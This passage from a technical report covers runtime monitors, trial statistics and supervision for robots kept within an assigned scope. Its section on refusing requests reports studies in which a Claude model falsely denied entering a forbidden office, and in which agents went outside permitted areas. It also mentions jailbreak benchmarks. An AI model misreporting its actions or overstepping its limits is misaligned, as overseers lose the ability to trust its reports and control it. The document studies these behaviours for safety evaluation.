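The simplest monitors compare the robot's position with a stored boundary, called a geofence, and its speed with a maximum. Nesti and colleagues combined distance and speed limits on a small rover that could reach about 3 m/s. As the rover approached a wall or obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 0.1 seconds, the interval between laser scans.

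They set the distances by experiment because the wheels slid on the corridor floor. They made the side zones smaller than the front one because larger zones would have caused many false stops in a corridor only about 2 m wide. That was reasonable for a network that normally drove at no more than 1 m/s, but the side zones would need new tests if an update made it drive faster.

For a geofence, engineers can calculate how far before the boundary the monitor must order a stop:

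d = vt + v²/(2a) + e

Here d is the margin, v is the robot's speed, t is the delay before the brakes take effect, a is the deceleration and e is the largest error in the measured position. Suppose the motorway robot drives at 5 m/s, has a delay of 0.5 seconds, brakes at 2 m/s² and knows its position to within 1 m:

d = 5 × 0.5 + 5²/(2 × 2) + 1 = 2.5 + 6.25 + 1 = 9.75 m

The monitor must therefore trigger the stop by the 1,990.25 m mark of the 2 km stretch. Stopping takes three seconds, not the two assumed in the model-checking example, so the engineers should correct that model. The model's 10 m of stopping room is still just enough, because the robot slows as it brakes and travels only 9.75 m.

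Slowing the robot to 2.5 m/s reduces the margin it needs to about 3.8 m. At full speed on a wet road that halves its deceleration, it needs 16 m. If its position updates only once a second, it may travel another 5 m before the monitor detects that it has reached the trigger point.

The end of the stretch is also easier to protect than the side. Suppose a robot 1 m wide drives along the middle of a 3 m hard shoulder, leaving 1 m on each side, and a steering fault turns it 10 degrees towards the live lane. At the agency's limit of 5 m/s, it travels 8.75 m before it stops and moves about 1.5 m sideways, into traffic, even if its measured position was exact. At 2 m/s it would stop in 2 m and move only 0.35 m sideways. The 5 m/s limit is therefore suitable for the end of the patrol but too fast for the side, unless a physical barrier separates the robot from the lane.

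### The control barrier condition

A geofence with a single trigger point lets the robot drive at full speed until it suddenly has to brake. A control barrier function reduces the permitted speed gradually instead. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the general theory. In its simplest form it has two parts:

Safe set: h(x) ≥ 0

Permitted command: ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

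Here x is the robot's state, such as its position and speed. The function h maps that state to a number that is positive inside the limit, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The command is u, and ḣ is the rate at which h would change if the robot carried out u. The positive constant α, measured per second, sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary.

For the end of the motorway stretch, h can be the distance left in metres. Driving forward at speed v reduces h by v metres each second, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. If α is 0.4 per second, the robot may drive at 5 m/s until it has 12.5 m left. With 5 m left it may drive at most 2 m/s, with 1 m left at most 0.4 m/s, and at the boundary it must stop. If the neural network requests 5 m/s with 5 m left, a filter changes the command to 2 m/s, the nearest permitted value. The filter leaves the network in control and corrects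 only the commands that break the condition, whereas a Simplex monitor replaces the controller altogether.

The brakes limit the choice of α. To follow the rule at 5 m/s, the robot must slow down at α × 5 m/s². With α at 0.4, that is 2 m/s², the most its brakes can deliver. With α at 0.5, it would have to slow down at 2.5 m/s², so it would exceed the speed limit it had calculated.

Ames and colleagues handle weak brakes by making the safe set smaller than the permitted area. Engineers choose an emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and define h as the least room the robot would have during that manoeuvre if it started now. For the motorway robot, h is the distance left minus v²/(2a). At 5 m/s, the safe set ends 6.25 m before the stretch does, which is the braking term in the margin above. The agency still has to allow for the delay and the position error.

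The condition also applies to a robot that is already outside its limits. If a gust or a sensor error puts the motorway robot 2 m past the end, the simple version of h is −2, and the condition requires the robot to reverse at 0.8 m/s or more. Ames and colleagues consider this return to the safe set an advantage. A highway agency might prefer that the robot stop and call its supervisor rather than reverse on a motorway, so it should choose between the two explicitly.

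Ames and colleagues demonstrated the method on small wheeled robots that kept to a lane and followed another robot at a safe distance. They also simulated a two-legged robot crossing stepping stones. Jäger and colleagues point out several practical problems. Small changes in the robot's state near the boundary can turn the correction on and off rapidly, which makes the robot jerk and wears out its motors. A valid h is also hard to construct for a robot with complicated motion and limited motors. Finally, the robot needs a fallback for cases where several limits together leave no permitted command, for example if debris slides towards it and the only way out is the live lane.

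### Refusing a job before it starts

A robot's speed and position are weak evidence of whether it should be doing the job at all. ROS 2 handles long jobs as "actions", in which one program sends a goal, such as driving to a point, and another accepts or rejects it, reports progress and returns a result. In *ROSMonitoring in Action*, Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) built a monitor that intercepts these messages and checks them against written rules.

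Before the robot accepts a goal, the monitor can refuse it and return a rejection so that the requesting program does not wait forever. Once the robot has accepted the goal, the monitor must send a cancellation for it. If the monitor only blocked the progress reports, the robot would carry on and the requesting program would stop receiving updates.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested the monitor on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. Their rules allowed the robot to drive only with its arm folded or in a carrying position, and forbade new arm movements or opening the gripper while it drove. Without the monitor, the robot moved its arm while driving in one scenario and dropped the box it was carrying in the other. When the monitor was running, it rejected both requests and the robot kept driving. Neither scenario included a request to start driving with the arm extended, so the monitor never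 had to block a drive because of the arm's starting position.

They also timed the monitor under 7,600 workload combinations. A typical run took about 6.5 times as long with the monitor as without it, but the jobs were small calculations that finished almost at once. With a single pair of programs, the monitor added roughly 5 to 8 milliseconds per job for the workloads they highlight, which would hardly matter on a 400-second patrol. The benchmark ran one job at a time and used a checker that approved everything, so complicated rules or several simultaneous jobs could cause longer delays.

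A monitor of this kind could stop the motorway robot from being sent into the service area by rejecting any destination outside the 2 km stretch, even one that a police officer had persuaded the supervisor to enter. A position monitor would intervene only after the robot had set off.

### Checking the conditions

The motorway robot's scope also depends on light and weather, which may weaken its perception well before it loses sight of the road. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, propose a confidence score that changes with the conditions. They start with a hazard, such as a self-parking car failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace its causes to things the car can measure, including rain, fog, light and its own speed.

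They put these causes into a Bayesian network, which records how the probability of each factor depends on others. As new sensor readings arrive, the software updates the probability that the pedestrian detector is working well enough and estimates how uncertain that probability is. The motorway agency could use this probability to slow the robot in drizzle and stop it in heavy rain, but the agency would have to choose and justify the thresholds.

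Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance connected the network to a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, and calculated scores while they changed the weather. They do not report whether low scores coincided with missed pedestrians, and they did not test a real car. Many of the starting probabilities come from expert judgement.

They also used software to learn the boundaries of the operational design domain from simulation data. As printed, one learned rule puts all speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the domain in certain light and fog. Another rule for the same light and fog allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain stays below a set level. An engineer would have to resolve this contradiction before loading the rules into a monitor.

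### A proposal for three layers

A robot that follows spoken or written instructions needs checks on its plan, its surroundings and its movements. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single check can cover all three, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Software can compare a plan with hospital policy before the robot moves, but it cannot check whether a corridor is blocked until sensors observe the corridor, or whether the robot will hit someone until the robot is moving.

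They therefore propose three layers, each with a guarantee that depends on the previous layer working correctly. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

| Layer | What it checks | In the care example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whether the plan matches the request and the rules | Rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on |
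| Operational | Whether the robot may act in the present conditions | Blocks Room 15 during a clinical procedure; limits speed in a dim corridor |
| Functional | Whether each movement is safe | Holds the robot when a resident enters the corridor; limits the force of its arm |

Bensalem and colleagues also describe a robot that can get through a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed there at certain hours under hospital policy. The operational layer would keep the robot out at those times, even if its collision avoidance worked perfectly. This extends the usual operational design domain by treating permission and privacy as conditions alongside light and obstacles. The functional layer also sends information back up. If someone has moved the furniture in Room 18, it reports the obstacle so that the software can make a new plan.

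The proposal includes a way to calculate overall reliability. If the three layers work correctly with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, and the operator doesn't know how often their failures coincide, the probability that all three work is guaranteed only to be at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77. If the earlier checks remove plans that would have caused trouble later, the second and third probabilities might rise to 0.94 and 0.96, which would make the overall probability 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.86. At that rate, a robot with 27 missions a day would have a failure in at least one layer on about four of them, though many of these failures might harm nobody.

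Bensalem and colleagues chose these numbers as illustrations, guided by tests of other systems. They did not build or test the three-layer robot. They explain when each check becomes possible, but give little evidence of how well anyone could carry it out. They also say that engineers would have to re-estimate the probabilities after replacing the language model.

### Why meaning is harder to monitor than place

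A monitor can enforce a boundary on the road because it can measure the robot's distance from it. The motorway robot also has an authority limit, which lets it report but not give orders, and distance from that limit cannot be measured. If the robot had a screen, it might display "stopped vehicle ahead", which is information, or "slow down now", which is an order. It might also display "please slow down", but nobody can say how far that is from the line between information and orders. Without that distance, engineers cannot calculate a margin or write a control barrier condition.

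Bensalem and colleagues encounter the same difficulty when they try to make guarantees weaken gradually instead of failing all at once. Their method needs to measure the distance between wanted and unwanted behaviour, and they know of no adequate measure for the meanings that language models handle. A small change of wording can reverse a sentence's meaning, and two sentences with no words in common can give the same order. Bensalem and colleagues also list translating intentions and policies automatically into checkable rules as an unsolved problem. One system they cite recovered about 90% of the relevant rules in tests on web tasks.

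Meaning also depends on the listener. A driver may take "please slow down" as advice from a highway agency's robot and as an order from a robot with police markings. The words are the same, so a monitor that checks only the message cannot detect the difference. The driver's reaction may reveal it, but only after the robot has sent the message.

Operators can often replace a limit that depends on what an action means with a cruder limit on something measurable. In the care example, software can turn "do not disturb" into a timetable of rest periods, which is easy to enforce but does not protect a resident who falls asleep at another time. The motorway agency could permit only two kinds of message, both addressed to the control room, because a monitor can check the type and recipient of every message exactly. The robot could still direct drivers by flashing its lamps or stopping in front of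 a car, so the agency would also have to restrict lamp patterns and stopping places. People would then need to review video of how drivers respond.

A second language model could screen messages that do not fit a fixed list, but Bensalem and colleagues warn that different language models share much of their training data and may fail on the same input. Misleading text, speech or images can also cause a language-driven robot to accept a request outside its scope, so the limits on its movements and powers should not depend on how it interprets the request.

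### Choosing a safe fallback state

Stopping is the easiest fallback to build and test. It often suits an inspection robot that carries nothing and works away from people, but in other settings it can create a new danger.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan, in central China. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, and some passengers hesitated to get out because of heavy traffic (GDN Online). Some cars stopped in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions but no injuries.

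Early accounts differ on whether the cars stopped as part of a planned fallback. Caixin Global reported that a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops, while The Next Web wrote that the cars froze without activating any emergency protocol. Either way, a stationary car was not in a safe state. The number of cars also mattered, because a city can send someone to move one stranded taxi fairly quickly, but a shared fault can strand a whole fleet and block the roads that rescuers need.

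A sudden stop during surgery may leave a tool inside the patient. A robot that halts mid-incision might hold a blade against tissue that still moves as the patient breathes. Cutting the power could make matters worse if the arm drops or a clamp opens. The surgical team therefore needs a fallback for each stage of the operation and the instruments to finish by hand.

| Situation | What may happen if the robot simply stops | A fallback to consider |
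|---|---|---|
| Crawler inspecting an empty pipe | Little immediate danger, but someone must retrieve it | Stop and keep the radio on |
| Motorway robot on the closed hard shoulder | It may block an ambulance | Stop at the outer edge and call the supervisor |
| Motorway robot in a live lane | Traffic may hit it | Leave the lane if the way is clear; otherwise warn drivers and request a lane closure |
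| Drone inspecting a bridge | It falls if the rotors stop | Fly clear and land in a place chosen beforehand |
| Robot milling bone | The cutter stays in the wound | Stop the cutter, withdraw it along a checked path and hand over to the surgeon |
| Instrument holding a blood vessel | Releasing it may cause bleeding, and holding it rigidly may tear tissue | Hold with limited force until the surgeon takes over |

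More complicated fallbacks depend on more working equipment. To leave a live lane, the motorway robot needs steering, power and a sensor that can detect oncoming traffic, and the original fault may have disabled any of them. The agency could prepare a sequence of fallbacks, beginning with leaving the lane and ending with a stop and a warning light on a separate battery. It should test each one with the relevant parts switched off.

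The operator must also decide who may restart the robot. Jäger and colleagues' monitor returns control to the neural network automatically once the robot is well inside its safe region, while Nesti and colleagues' rover waits for a person after a full stop. An automatic return is reasonable after a brief steering error. But if the motorway robot stopped because its camera failed, it may register the road as clear only because it can no longer detect the cars, so a person should inspect it before it moves again.

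## Laboratory and simulation trials

Controlled trials can supply the measurements needed for the calculations behind proofs and monitors, such as how quickly a robot stops or how often it drifts. But most trials record only whether the robot finished its job. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, reviewed how researchers test robots that carry out single steps of an operation. They found no standard set of measures. One of the most common was the success rate, which does not show how the robot reached its result.

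Suppose the highway agency tests the motorway robot on 100 missions. The robot finishes 88 within its scope, finishes 7 after crossing its boundary, and stops early on the other 5. The agency needs to know both the robot's 95% success rate and its 7% violation rate.

The choice of test cases also affects the score. Nagy and Haidegger note that in human surgery, a beginner who takes only low-risk patients may have a lower death rate than an expert who takes the hardest cases. A road patrol robot has the same advantage if its testers use only an empty hard shoulder in good light.

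### Autonomous surgery on animal tissue

The best-known early trial of autonomous soft-tissue surgery used the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (2022), Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues used it to sew together the cut ends of the small bowel in live pigs, then monitored the animals for a week. The robot generated several stitching plans and carried out the one a person chose. On artificial tissue, its stitches were more consistent than those of expert surgeons.

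The researchers measured success at the task by the spacing and depth of the stitches, the time taken and the pressure at which the join leaked. They also counted how often the needle needed repositioning. This count comes closer to measuring departures from the plan, but a robot that misplaces a stitch in the correct piece of bowel is still working within its scope.

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot by imitation to do the part of a gallbladder removal in which a surgeon closes and cuts two tubes, the duct that drains the gallbladder and the artery that supplies it. They divided this into 17 tasks: gripping the gallbladder, placing three clips on each tube, cutting each tube once, and backing the tool away after every clip and cut. For training, people operated the robot by hand on organs from dead pigs, producing about 17 hours of recordings with roughly 16,000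 short movements.

The robot uses two models. The high-level model uses camera images to produce a short instruction in ordinary language, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. The low-level model turns that instruction and the images into arm movements. If an arm goes off course, the high-level model can issue a correction, such as moving the arm further left, then return to the original task. The researchers trained it partly on examples of people recovering from mistakes.

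The researchers then tested the robot on eight pig gallbladders it had not seen in training. It completed all 17 tasks on each one. Nobody corrected its movements, though a person changed its tools. The robot made some mistakes, such as approaching a tube badly, but recovered from them. A hospital would want to know how often the robot corrected itself and how close each mistake came to causing damage, because the 100% success rate includes procedures in which it had to recover several times.

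In this trial, success overlaps with staying within the task, since a robot that cut the wrong tube would fail. The overlap is only partial because an organ outside the body has no blood flow, so a careless touch that would make a patient bleed might leave no trace. Such an organ also doesn't move with breathing. Nagy and Haidegger grade the realism of test settings from 1 to 5 and give a living body, with all its movements, as an example of the top grade. STAR was tested in that setting, but SRT-H was not.

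The division between the two models could help with oversight because the high-level model gives its instructions in words. A runtime monitor could compare each instruction with a fixed sequence and block a cut if the clips were not yet in place. The monitor would need a separate sensor to confirm the clips, and it could not detect when the low-level model carried out a correct instruction on the wrong tube.

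Newer research mostly tries to make this kind of training easier. Two papers from August 2026, *SurgVIL* and *Surgical WAM*, address the shortage of surgical training data, the first by using open-source videos of operations. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tests a smaller role, in which the robot manages the thread while a human surgeon stitches, and finds this feasible. That role gives the robot much less authority over the patient than cutting does.

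Human trials of learning-based surgical robots still seem some way off. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 220 studies of such robots, which learn by trial and error, by imitation or from foundation models. Most of the evidence came from simulation, and the review found no report of a robot trained by trial and error operating autonomously on a living person. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints in learning, formal verification or tests designed around regulations. Most surgical robots cleared by American regulators only assist a surgeon, who stays in control.

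### What eight successes establish

A perfect result in a small trial is compatible with a fairly high failure rate. If a robot's true success rate is p, and the trials are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is p⁸. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

p = 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.69

A robot with a true success rate below 69% would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding on all eight organs, so 69% is the one-sided 95% lower bound on the gallbladder robot's success rate. Its true rate may be much higher, but eight organs are too few to rule out a failure rate of 31%.

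The researchers could also count tasks instead of organs. The robot completed 8 × 17 = 136 tasks without a final failure, which puts the lower bound on the success rate for a single task at about 98%. But a patient needs all 17 tasks to succeed, and 0.978¹⁷ is again about 0.69. Counting tasks also assumes that they fail independently, which is doubtful because one unusual organ could make all of them harder.

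The same formula gives the limits for longer runs without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If a robot completes more than about 30 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is close to 3 divided by the number of trials, a shortcut known as the rule of three. The rule applies to any yes-or-no outcome, so an operator can use it for actions outside the robot's assigned work as well as for failed tasks. The result covers only conditions like those in the trial, so a bench trial on eight pig organs provides no statistical bound for human patients.

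### A factory demonstration and a simulated humanoid

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest robot foundation model on 10 November 2026. The company tested it with the robot maker Apptronik on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), a humanoid called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and arranged them on trays in the order each car needed, succeeding 96% of the time.

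The 96% success rate is more informative when the number of attempts is given. If the robot had succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the lower bound on its success rate would be about 82%, compared with about 91% for 96 of 100. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao said that closing the remaining 4% would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

The 96% measures success at the task. To judge whether the robot stayed within its assigned work, readers also need to know what happened in the other 4%. A bracket in the wrong slot could delay a car, while an arm that swings into the next workstation could injure someone. A manufacturer could report these two kinds of failure separately without running more trials.

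DeepMind also evaluated the model on more than 200 laboratory tasks, and some of the tests measured task success and safety together. The model includes a method that checks the robot's reasoning while it acts. According to DeepMind figures reported by Infobae, safe task completion rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. An operator would also need to know the starting rates. If the 43% is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 30% to 43% or from 60% to 86%, and neither result would be good enough for a hospital corridor.

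According to UA.News, Parada told reporters that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in specific scenarios and the ability to do many kinds of task. This trade-off is a reason for an organisation with one well-defined job to use a version of the model adapted to it. The research organisation Epoch AI says that most demonstrations already use robots tuned for particular tasks and settings, and warns against assuming that the results transfer to others.

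General-purpose language models can also control robots. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported a test of nine models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model wrote and ran code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. For each of ten tasks, a model practised in five scenes, kept its notes and code, and then attempted ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

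The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part on a conveyor and walking to a goal, but in only 21 of the 60 attempts at the other tasks. No model put any laundry into the washing machine.

Several of the tasks counted an attempt as successful only if the robot also stayed within a limit. When pouring water through a coffee dripper, the robot had to deliver at least 150 ml and spill no more than 5%. When watering plants, it could spill up to 20%. In the walking task, every model reached the goal without moving a package in all ten of its attempts, although ten perfect attempts by one model are still compatible with a failure rate of 26%.

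In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the nine models that a dish was fragile, but seven of them broke it at least once, according to Laurente-Ticong in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. All nine could presumably have explained how to handle a fragile dish, but handling one also required control of grip and movement, and grasping was a persistent problem throughout the test.

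Tests of separate tasks can also miss failures on a complete job. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* describes Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark from late November 2026 with 16 complete workflows in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five workflows when it controlled free-floating grippers and a movable camera. None of the nine models completed any when they had to work through a simulated robot body with ordinary mechanical limits. Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 shorter tasks that began from a prepared state.

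Performance can also change without a new model. In a separate experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, researchers at Robocurve changed the software through which Astra controlled physical robot arms. Astra then stood three bottles upright in 10 of 10 attempts, up from 5 of 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. An operator that recorded only the model's name would have missed this change. Faster arms might also need more room to stop, so the operator should repeat the safety tests even when an update clearly improves the work.

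### Refusing unsafe and unassigned requests

Google DeepMind (2026) introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark in July 2026. It tests whether a model that plans a robot's work refuses unsafe commands to the robot's control tools, predicts when a task is impossible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The last two abilities matter for scope because a robot that overestimates what it can do may start a job that it cannot finish safely.

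DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 with ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark of dangerous requests disguised so that the robot might accept them. Infobae reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier model. UA.News, summarising an Ars Technica article, gives the figures as 98.8% and 73.5% and says the benchmark has 1,500 prompts. Both accounts describe a large improvement, though they may refer to different versions or ways of scoring.

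Even so, a small failure rate can matter when people keep making such requests. If a hospital robot received ten a day and accepted 1.2% of them, it would accept about one every eight days. A separate limit on its movements or tools might still prevent harm.

A robot also has to refuse harmless requests that fall outside its assigned work. If a visitor asks the linen robot to carry a bag to another ward, a benchmark of dangerous requests would not count acceptance as an error, but the hospital would, because the robot has permission to carry only linen. A general benchmark cannot include every hospital's permissions, so the hospital has to write some of its own test cases from its scope table.

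Those cases should include requests that the robot ought to accept. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic advises measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. If trials measured only the first, a linen robot that refused everything would get a perfect score. Anthropic also recommends testing longer conversations, because people may reach a harmful request gradually. On the motorway, a police officer might ask the supervisor to send the robot to the end of its stretch, then a few metres past it, then into the service area.

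A model may also answer correctly in text but act wrongly when controlling a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) compared five Claude models' written answers with their actions in six everyday situations. The models were nearly always safe and honest in written hypotheticals, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations.

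Another scenario limited where the robot could go. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. Operators should not rely only on a robot's own account of its violations. A position log kept by a separate component would have recorded the entry regardless of what the model reported.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so their percentages do not estimate how often such failures would happen in real homes or offices. The comparison between text and robot is more informative than either rate alone, and it suggests that a supplier's written refusal tests do not cover the part of the system that turns a decision into movement.

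Software agents also go outside their assigned limits. In November 2026 Anthropic published a test called Siren, which gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened computer environments and left something useful outside the permitted area. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent models went, tried to go or looked outside that area 21–32% of the time. They rarely misused what they found. When their instructions described the boundary and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. The agents worked with files and networks in scenarios meant to tempt them, so applying these results to robots is an inference. It seems reasonable to state a robot's limits explicitly in its instructions, but a robot that misperceives which room it is in could still break them.

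### Why rare violations need so many missions

To show that the motorway robot violates its scope on fewer than 1 mission in 10,000, the agency would need about 30,000 missions without a violation, by the rule of three. At 10,000 missions a year, that would take three years.

A single violation during those years would extend the trial to nearly five years, because the agency would need about 47,000 missions with no more than one violation to support the same claim. Even a robot that meets the requirement could easily commit a violation in that time. If its true rate were 1 in 20,000, half the maximum allowed, it would have only about a 22% chance of completing 30,000 missions without one. At 1 in 100,000, the chance would be 74%.

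The calculation also assumes that the robot and its surroundings stay the same. An update to the robot's steering software after two years could make the first 20,000 missions poor evidence for the new version. The agency could argue that some of the old evidence still applies, for example if an update changed only the colour of a warning light, but it would have to make that argument separately.

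Using several robots would shorten the trial. Ten identical robots could complete 30,000 missions in under four months, but they might do so entirely in summer and miss the low winter sun. They would also share any software fault, so the agency would need to spread the missions over different places and conditions.

Driverless cars have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate per mile was no higher than that of American drivers. The motorway agency's target is less demanding, but a small public body could still struggle to wait three years before deciding whether to approve a robot.

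### Hard cases and simulated missions

Testers can reduce the number of missions by concentrating on the conditions in which they expect violations. Suppose the motorway robot leaves its stretch only when it loses its satellite signal near the boundary, and this happens on 1 mission in 1,000. To keep the overall rate below 1 in 10,000, it must then leave the stretch in fewer than 1 in 10 of those cases:

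1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

The agency can block the signal on purpose and count the violations. If 29 trials produce none, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in 10, because at a rate of 1 in 10 the chance of 29 trials without a violation is just under 5% (0.9²⁹). Testers could finish in a day or two, compared with three years of ordinary missions.

This large reduction in trials depends on two assumptions. The first is that the signal fails on only 1 mission in 1,000. If it fails on 1 in 100, the same 29 trials support an overall rate of only 1 in 1,000. The agency can check the figure fairly cheaply by recording satellite reception along the route before it deploys the robot.

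The second assumption, that nothing else causes a violation, is harder to check. If a reflective lorry could confuse the robot's laser scanner, 29 tests with a blocked signal would not reveal it. The agency could add tests for every cause that its engineers and road workers can think of, but the 29 trials would still not put an upper bound on the rate of violations from an unknown cause. Only missions under ordinary conditions, or evidence from very similar robots, could do that.

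Simulation reduces the time further. If a mission lasts 400 seconds and the agency runs 1,000 simulated robots at normal speed, it can complete 30,000 missions in 3 hours and 20 minutes. Simulations can also include crashes and medical emergencies that nobody would stage on a road.

Researchers often combine simulation with deliberately frequent hazards, a method called importance sampling. Suppose fog occurs on 1 real mission in 10,000, but the testers put it into 1 simulated mission in 10. Fog is then 1,000 times as common as in reality, so each violation in fog counts as only one thousandth of a violation. If 200 violations occur in 10,000 simulated missions, all in fog, the estimated real rate is:

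200 × 1/1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1/50,000

Without the change, the testers would expect only one foggy mission in the whole set, and might conclude that the robot never leaves its stretch. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated cars to make dangerous manoeuvres at the moments that mattered most. This made evaluating a driverless car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

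The result of a simulation trial depends on how closely the simulation matches the robot and its surroundings. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot, for example, strayed much further in reality than in their simplest simulation. Shahid and colleagues found seven studies that tested a surgical robot both in simulation and physically. The physical robot's success rate was 10 percentage points higher than the simulated robot's in one comparison, but 50 points lower in another. Average position error differed by at most 0.61 mm, so a robot's position could match well even where its success rate might not.

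People are especially hard to simulate. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a warehouse robot company whose simulation assumed that workers would always go to the nearest robot. Real workers did not always do this, and the small difference greatly affected how well the company's software worked. A motorway simulation might assume that drivers stay in their cars after a breakdown, when some will stand beside the robot to film it or ask it for help.

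Simulation is better at finding failures than at showing that a failure is very rare. An agency testing a road patrol robot could simulate 100,000 missions, select the ones that came closest to a violation, and repeat a sample of them with the real robot on a closed road. If the robot's stopping distances and positions match the simulation, the simulated violation rate becomes more believable. If they don't, the agency should correct the simulation before calculating a rate.

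### People who supervise automation

Many robots are supposed to have a person ready to intervene if testing missed a problem. Experiments suggest that people intervene poorly when they rarely have to.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, asked 40 people to operate a simple flight simulator. Participants had to steer and manage fuel while an automated system monitored the engines for faults, and had to notice any faults it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group detected far fewer of the system's failures than the other group.

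People detected the failures well when engine monitoring was their only task, however reliable the system was. The experiment suggests that if a highway agency gave a robot's supervisor other work because the robot seldom needs help, the supervisor would be less likely to notice a failure.

Frequent failures may also keep people more alert than real work would. In a later experiment, reported in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman let the automation fail only once in 30 minutes. More of the people who also had to steer and manage fuel detected the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten.

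Supervising the motorway robot would take much more patience. In the earlier calculation, the robot tries to leave its stretch on 1 mission in 1,000, or ten times a year. The supervisor would watch for an average of 110 hours between attempts, and the runtime monitor would stop nearly all of these attempts before the supervisor needed to act. A half-hour laboratory session cannot reproduce these conditions.

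Watching a robot does not ensure that a person will intervene in time. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. The car eventually failed to avoid an obstacle, either a stationary car or a large bag. The researchers had explained the system's limits to some drivers, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 hit the obstacle while looking at it. Some had apparently expected the car to avoid it.

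A hospital that checks only whether a surgeon is watching the screen could miss how quickly the surgeon can take over. Nagy and Haidegger point out that more autonomous surgical robots must detect unexpected events and either resolve them or prompt the surgeon to take over, which makes the robots' reaction time critical. The surgeon's reaction time matters just as much. A useful trial would measure the time from when the robot begins to go wrong until the patient is safe, and would include surgeons who have already watched the robot succeed many times.

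Operators can also rehearse failures during normal work. The agency could occasionally show the motorway supervisor a simulated boundary crossing and record whether the supervisor presses stop in time. It would have to keep the exercise separate from the real controls so that a real emergency during a rehearsal still reached the supervisor. One rehearsal a week would give the agency about 50 measurements a year. Over the same period there would be ten real attempts, and the monitor would stop most of them before the supervisor could react.

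## Regulatory and safety records of medical robots

After finishing its trials, a company still needs permission to sell a medical robot. In the United States, it applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes its decisions with a summary of the evidence. A hospital can use these records to learn which operations and patients the FDA has assessed a robot for, but they contain much less about what surgeons do with the robot afterwards.

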